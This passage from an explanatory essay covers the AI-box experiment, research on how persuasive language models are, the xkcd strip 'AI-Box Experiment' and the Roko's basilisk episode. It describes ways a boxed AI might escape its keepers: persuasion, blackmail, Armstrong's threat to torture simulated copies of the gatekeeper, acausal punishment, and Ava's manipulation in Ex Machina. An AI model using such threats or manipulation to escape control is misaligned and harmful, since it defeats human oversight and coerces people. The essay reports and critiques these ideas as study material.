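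Planning to publish can also change how people play. The gatekeeper has his reputation to protect, and the AI party may hold back anything too personal. Requiring players to publish every log would end selective publication, but the logs would not show what happens in private games.

*gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, an AI player's account of a loss, mentions plenty of applicants for the gatekeeper's role, but other LessWrong users have complained of a shortage of people willing to play the AI. Most of what the public knows about winning as the AI therefore comes from a handful of players. After Datawitch's loss, one reader offered to play as the gatekeeper and stake at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, anyone with more than about a 9% chance of winning would have reason to take the bet.

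### Controlled studies of persuasion

Experiments on persuasion by language models avoid several of these problems. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an online quiz with 1,242 US participants. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and randomly assigned some of them to chat with a persuader, either a person working for a bonus or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for a particular answer, which might be right or wrong. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time with the model and 59.9% with a human persuader.

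The model was also better than the paid humans at leading people to wrong answers. This resembles the box game in that following bad advice cost the quiz takers money. But the quiz takers were trying to find the right answers and often did not know them, so they had good reason to listen, whereas a gatekeeper knows from the start which choice keeps his money.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. When the researchers combined the methods that made a model most persuasive, a conversation moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. These are large effects for one short conversation, but someone who moves from 10 to 36 on that scale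 still disagrees.

Voters who have already chosen a candidate are somewhat closer to a gatekeeper who has made up his mind. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

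These three studies used random assignment and large samples, so they could measure average effects that a few volunteers' games could not, and other researchers can examine their data. Newer models may well be more persuasive than the ones they used. But none of the studies asked people to resolve beforehand to refuse a particular act and then tried to make them do it. An average shift in opinion does not show how many people would break such a resolution, especially after hours of pressure instead of a few minutes.

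The Eclipse Phase forum user who discussed prisons wanted a proper study of the box game, ideally in a peer-reviewed journal, with full transcripts, cut only where the AI party's blackmail became too sensitive. He knew some of the people involved in Yudkowsky's games and thought they were sincere. He doubted anyone would run the study, because the researchers most interested in the question had already convinced themselves of the answer.

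## The xkcd comic and the Roko's basilisk episode

On 21 November 2014, Randall Munroe published "AI-Box Experiment", number 1450 in his stick-figure webcomic xkcd. Two recurring characters, Cueball and Black Hat, stand beside a laptop connected to a box. Cueball explains that the box holds a superintelligent AI, which "can convince anyone of anything", so nobody who talks to it could keep it contained. Black Hat, who likes causing trouble, says "Cool. Let's open it" and shakes the AI out. It appears as a small glowing star, tells them it liked the box and asks to go back. When Black Hat refuses, it fills the panel with blinding light and repeats the demand in huge letters until he gives in.

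The strip reverses the game, since the AI wants to be inside and nobody has to persuade Black Hat to open the box. Yudkowsky's games could not test a keeper like him, because they required a gatekeeper who meant to keep the AI in. Readers of explain xkcd, a wiki that annotates the strip in its entry *AI-box experiment*, disagreed about whether the AI persuades Black Hat at the end or merely frightens him. One of them pointed out that Munroe could not write a superintelligent argument, and took the special effects as a stand-in for one.

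Cueball's claim is much stronger than the games could support. In each game, Yudkowsky only had to get one gatekeeper to agree to one act, whereas convincing anyone of anything would mean succeeding with every person on every subject. Three wins fall far short of showing that, although two losses by a human don't refute it either. Cueball's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, so rejecting the claim is no reason to trust the box. An AI only has to persuade someone with the authority to open it.

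Some researchers have seriously proposed building an AI that prefers to stay in its box. According to the explain xkcd entry, their reasoning is that it may be easier to specify the goal of staying put and answering questions than the goal of doing good in the world. Such an AI is often called an oracle. Commenting on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that an oracle that manipulated outside events to keep itself boxed would be a poor design, since that amounts to setting up a second AI outside to keep the first one in. Another user imagined the comic's AI coming out again for ten minutes to arrange the end of all life on Earth, so that nobody could reopen the box.

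### The hover text

Each xkcd strip has an extra joke that appears when the reader holds the cursor over the picture. In this one, Munroe says he is helping to build his own AI, which will torture forever anybody who did not mock "the Roko's Basilisk people". Roko's basilisk is a 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who knew of it and did not help to create it. Anyone who fears that AI seems to have as much reason to fear Munroe's. Since people can invent such threats to punish any behaviour, the joke is also an objection to the argument.

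### Roko's argument

Roko, a LessWrong user, posted the argument in July 2010. Readers named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

Roko's argument relies on an idea about cooperation. Suppose two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But someone playing against an exact copy of himself knows that both will choose alike, so he should cooperate, because each will get either $10 or $1. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that recommends cooperation in such cases. The players need not live at the same time, as long as each can predict how the other reasons. This is the basis of acausal trade.

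Roko applied the idea to threats:

1. A benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as soon as possible, because people die every day that it does not.
2. It cannot affect the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do.
3. If they predict that it will punish those who knew about the dangers facing humanity and did not give all they could to reduce them, some will give more.
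4. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that carries out the punishment.
5. The people most at risk are those who have thought about this argument, because they are best able to predict the AI.

Roko concluded that nobody should build a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, one that would pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. He was not asking for donations, and the later belief that LessWrong used the basilisk to raise money reverses his argument.

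The main objection is to the fourth step. Once the AI exists, people have already helped or not helped. Punishing them would use up resources and change nothing, so the AI has no reason to do it. Roko's supporters could reply that an agent able to keep a promise that is no longer useful could carry out a threat in the same way. But the AI would do best if people believed the threat and the AI then didn't carry it out. To rule out a bluff, a person would have to know in detail how the AI reasons, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody, himself included, had the necessary knowledge.

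He also recommended ignoring all such blackmail, which removes the motive for it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014), one user asked what would happen if the AI committed to punishing people even when the threat failed. Another answered that if people refuse, the AI never gets built. A third noted that this works only if everyone refuses, because others might build it anyway. Refusal therefore doesn't fully protect any one person, and the objection about knowledge is more convincing.

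A user in the same discussion compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. Just as there could be many gods with conflicting demands, there could be an AI that rewards people for not helping Roko's AI. Someone replied that the possibilities do not cancel out exactly, since humans will build any future AI and we know something about what humans want. That is true, but it is not nearly enough to show that the AI would torture anyone.

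### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied the next day with a furious comment, partly in capitals, calling Roko an idiot. He said he was removing the post because it could give people nightmares, which Roko said had already happened to someone at the Singularity Institute, and because it could give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail people who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in that much detail knew enough to succeed, and he was not sure that he knew enough himself. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years.

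The ban made the argument famous. A few months later, an editor of RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience, inferred from the ban that people on LessWrong believed in the danger. Because LessWrong users could not discuss the matter on their own site, RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years. By June 2014, the story had reached the community weblog MetaFilter. There, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014) quotes a passage about LessWrong users so distressed that they tried to work out how to erase all evidence of themselves to prevent any future AI from reconstructing them. The passage also says that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk would work.

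In July 2014, David Auerbach brought the story to a much larger audience with an article in the online magazine Slate, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He wrote that Yudkowsky considered the idea itself dangerous, though he did not claim that Yudkowsky expected the AI to exist. He also wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted the idea's premises, but gave no evidence of how many. Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, said only a few took the idea very seriously.

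Yudkowsky said on Reddit that he had been foolish to shout at Roko and delete the post, and that he should have made it clear that he did not think Roko was right. He had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would harm its readers had immediately published it. He treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that could cause harm by being spread. He thought some variant of the argument might be dangerous, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading it.

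Yudkowsky gave this explanation four years later, when he had a reputation to repair, but his original 2010 comment partly supports it. In that comment he doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed. He also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do terrible things, so readers had reason to think he was alarmed. He rejected Roko's argument but feared that a better version might work, and many people who retold the story said instead that he believed in the basilisk.

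Munroe's joke may reflect the same confusion. The explain xkcd entry suggests either that he was making fun of people who take the idea seriously, or that he had picked up the false story that somebody was trying to build the AI. The hover text fits both readings.

### What connects the basilisk to the games

Yudkowsky had played all five games by October 2008, nearly two years before Roko's post, so the basilisk cannot have inspired them. He is the main connection between the two, because he devised both the games and the decision theory that Roko used, and he deleted Roko's post. Both times, people became more curious because he withheld something. But the players had agreed to secrecy in advance, whereas the post he deleted contained an argument that people had already read.

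A closer resemblance is the idea of an AI that threatens simulated people. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described such a threat in "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010), posted on LessWrong a few months before Roko's post. In it, a boxed AI tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Each copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will be tortured only if it refuses to open the box. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

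If Dave cannot tell himself from the copies and considers each possibility equally likely, then with N copies his chance of being the original is 1/(N + 1), or about one in a million for a million copies. The philosopher Adam Elga had defended this kind of reasoning in "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief" (2004). In his example, a villain learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that the villain ought to surrender.

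LessWrong readers mostly recommended switching the AI off. Yudkowsky said he would always press the reset button, so any AI able to simulate him would know the threat was pointless. Someone answered that the AI could simulate people very like him who did not press it. Other readers doubted that an AI could learn enough through a text terminal to copy a person. One argued that a simulated Dave has no power to release anything, so only the real Dave's choice matters, and the AI cannot torture the real Dave. This doesn't quite remove the threat, because a copy could still suffer for refusing, and Dave cannot be certain he isn't a copy.

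Armstrong's AI already exists, can talk to its keeper, Dave, and wants something he can do immediately, whereas Roko's AI does not exist yet and never speaks to anyone. Dave might also give in because he fears for himself, without relying on any unusual theory of rational choice.

A LessWrong commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had won by persuading Carl Shulman and others with something like acausal trade, and that the gatekeepers who held out either did not see its implications or did not trust the theory behind it. Another user replied that Yudkowsky had played all the games before the relevant decision theories were publicly known in enough detail for such an argument to make sense to a gatekeeper. This is a good objection, because even if Yudkowsky had the ideas before he published them, he would have had to teach them to a sceptic in a few hours and then frighten him with them. It does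 not rule out a plain threat to torture copies, which needs no new theory. One LessWrong user believed that a player had once won a game with a threat of that sort, but did not say which game or how they knew.

### How readers reacted to the comic

The LessWrong post about the strip opened with a prediction that the site would get a fair number of visitors who had looked up the experiment. Some users wanted to greet them with accessible articles on AI boxing and with the mathematical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One user was mildly annoyed that many people would now learn of the box together with an unimportant and very speculative idea that the comic presented as something to mock. The discussion bore out this concern, as it ran to more than 200 comments and most of the longer exchanges were about the basilisk or Yudkowsky's handling of it.

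Yudkowsky posted a long reply on Reddit's xkcd forum, accusing RationalWiki of spreading falsehoods about him. Neither the comic nor the other commenters had mentioned RationalWiki. The moderators removed his comment under a rule against being antagonistic and later restored an edited version. He complained, among other things, that RationalWiki had wrongly claimed that timeless decision theory treats punishing a copy of a person as punishing that person, a question the theory does not address. Some LessWrong users agreed that RationalWiki had made an error but saw no sign of malice.

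The most popular advice was to joke about it. One commenter drafted a cheerful apology for him, saying that he had overreacted, that everyone else had overreacted to that, and that he had written more sensible things since. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for the institute. Others wanted a calm, factual page that people would find when they searched for the basilisk, since the top result was RationalWiki's. A few doubted that anything would help, because critics would call a joke unrepentant and a serious answer obsessive.

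Yudkowsky said he was leaving the discussion up because he felt too lethargic to delete it. By October 2015, when LessWrong published a detailed page on the basilisk, the ban was no longer in force.

### Later appearances

Since then, the box and the basilisk have mostly been discussed separately. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* is about the box, and whether a reader could talk to the AI for five hours without opening it. Yudkowsky's minimum was two hours. The article treats this purely as a thought experiment and doesn't mention that anyone had tried it. Its AI makes a threat much like Armstrong's, but with a trillion simulated people instead of several million, and also offers endless euphoria to those who open the box.

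People often compare the AI-box experiment with Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), in which an inventor invites a young programmer to assess Ava, an android he keeps locked in his house. Ava wins the programmer's sympathy, escapes with his help and leaves him trapped inside. The inventor had secretly been testing whether she could use the programmer to get out. The programmer is a much easier target than Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, since he never resolved to keep Ava in and did not know that the test was whether she could escape.

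In 2018, Elon Musk thought of a pun joining Roko's basilisk to rococo, the ornate 18th-century style, and found that the musician Grimes had already made it. The video for her 2015 song "Flesh Without Blood" has a character called Rococo Basilisk. Musk contacted her, and they became a couple. An article in The Conversation, which publishes work by academics, tells this story and explains Roko's argument, but it doesn't mention the AI-box experiment. The only boxes in the article are the two in Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that a near-perfect predictor has already filled.

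The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), studied the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, in which people who think of themselves as secular return to religious ideas. She was interested in how much the argument owes to older religious arguments, and in a community that opposed religion but came to imagine a powerful being with its own intentions. Her references include a comment by Yudkowsky from the LessWrong discussion of the xkcd strip, but the paper is about the basilisk rather than the AI-box games.

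"Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, also refers to the basilisk. The same year, The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written on her blog that she came to expect that a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This is almost the opposite of Roko's threat, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for doing too little.
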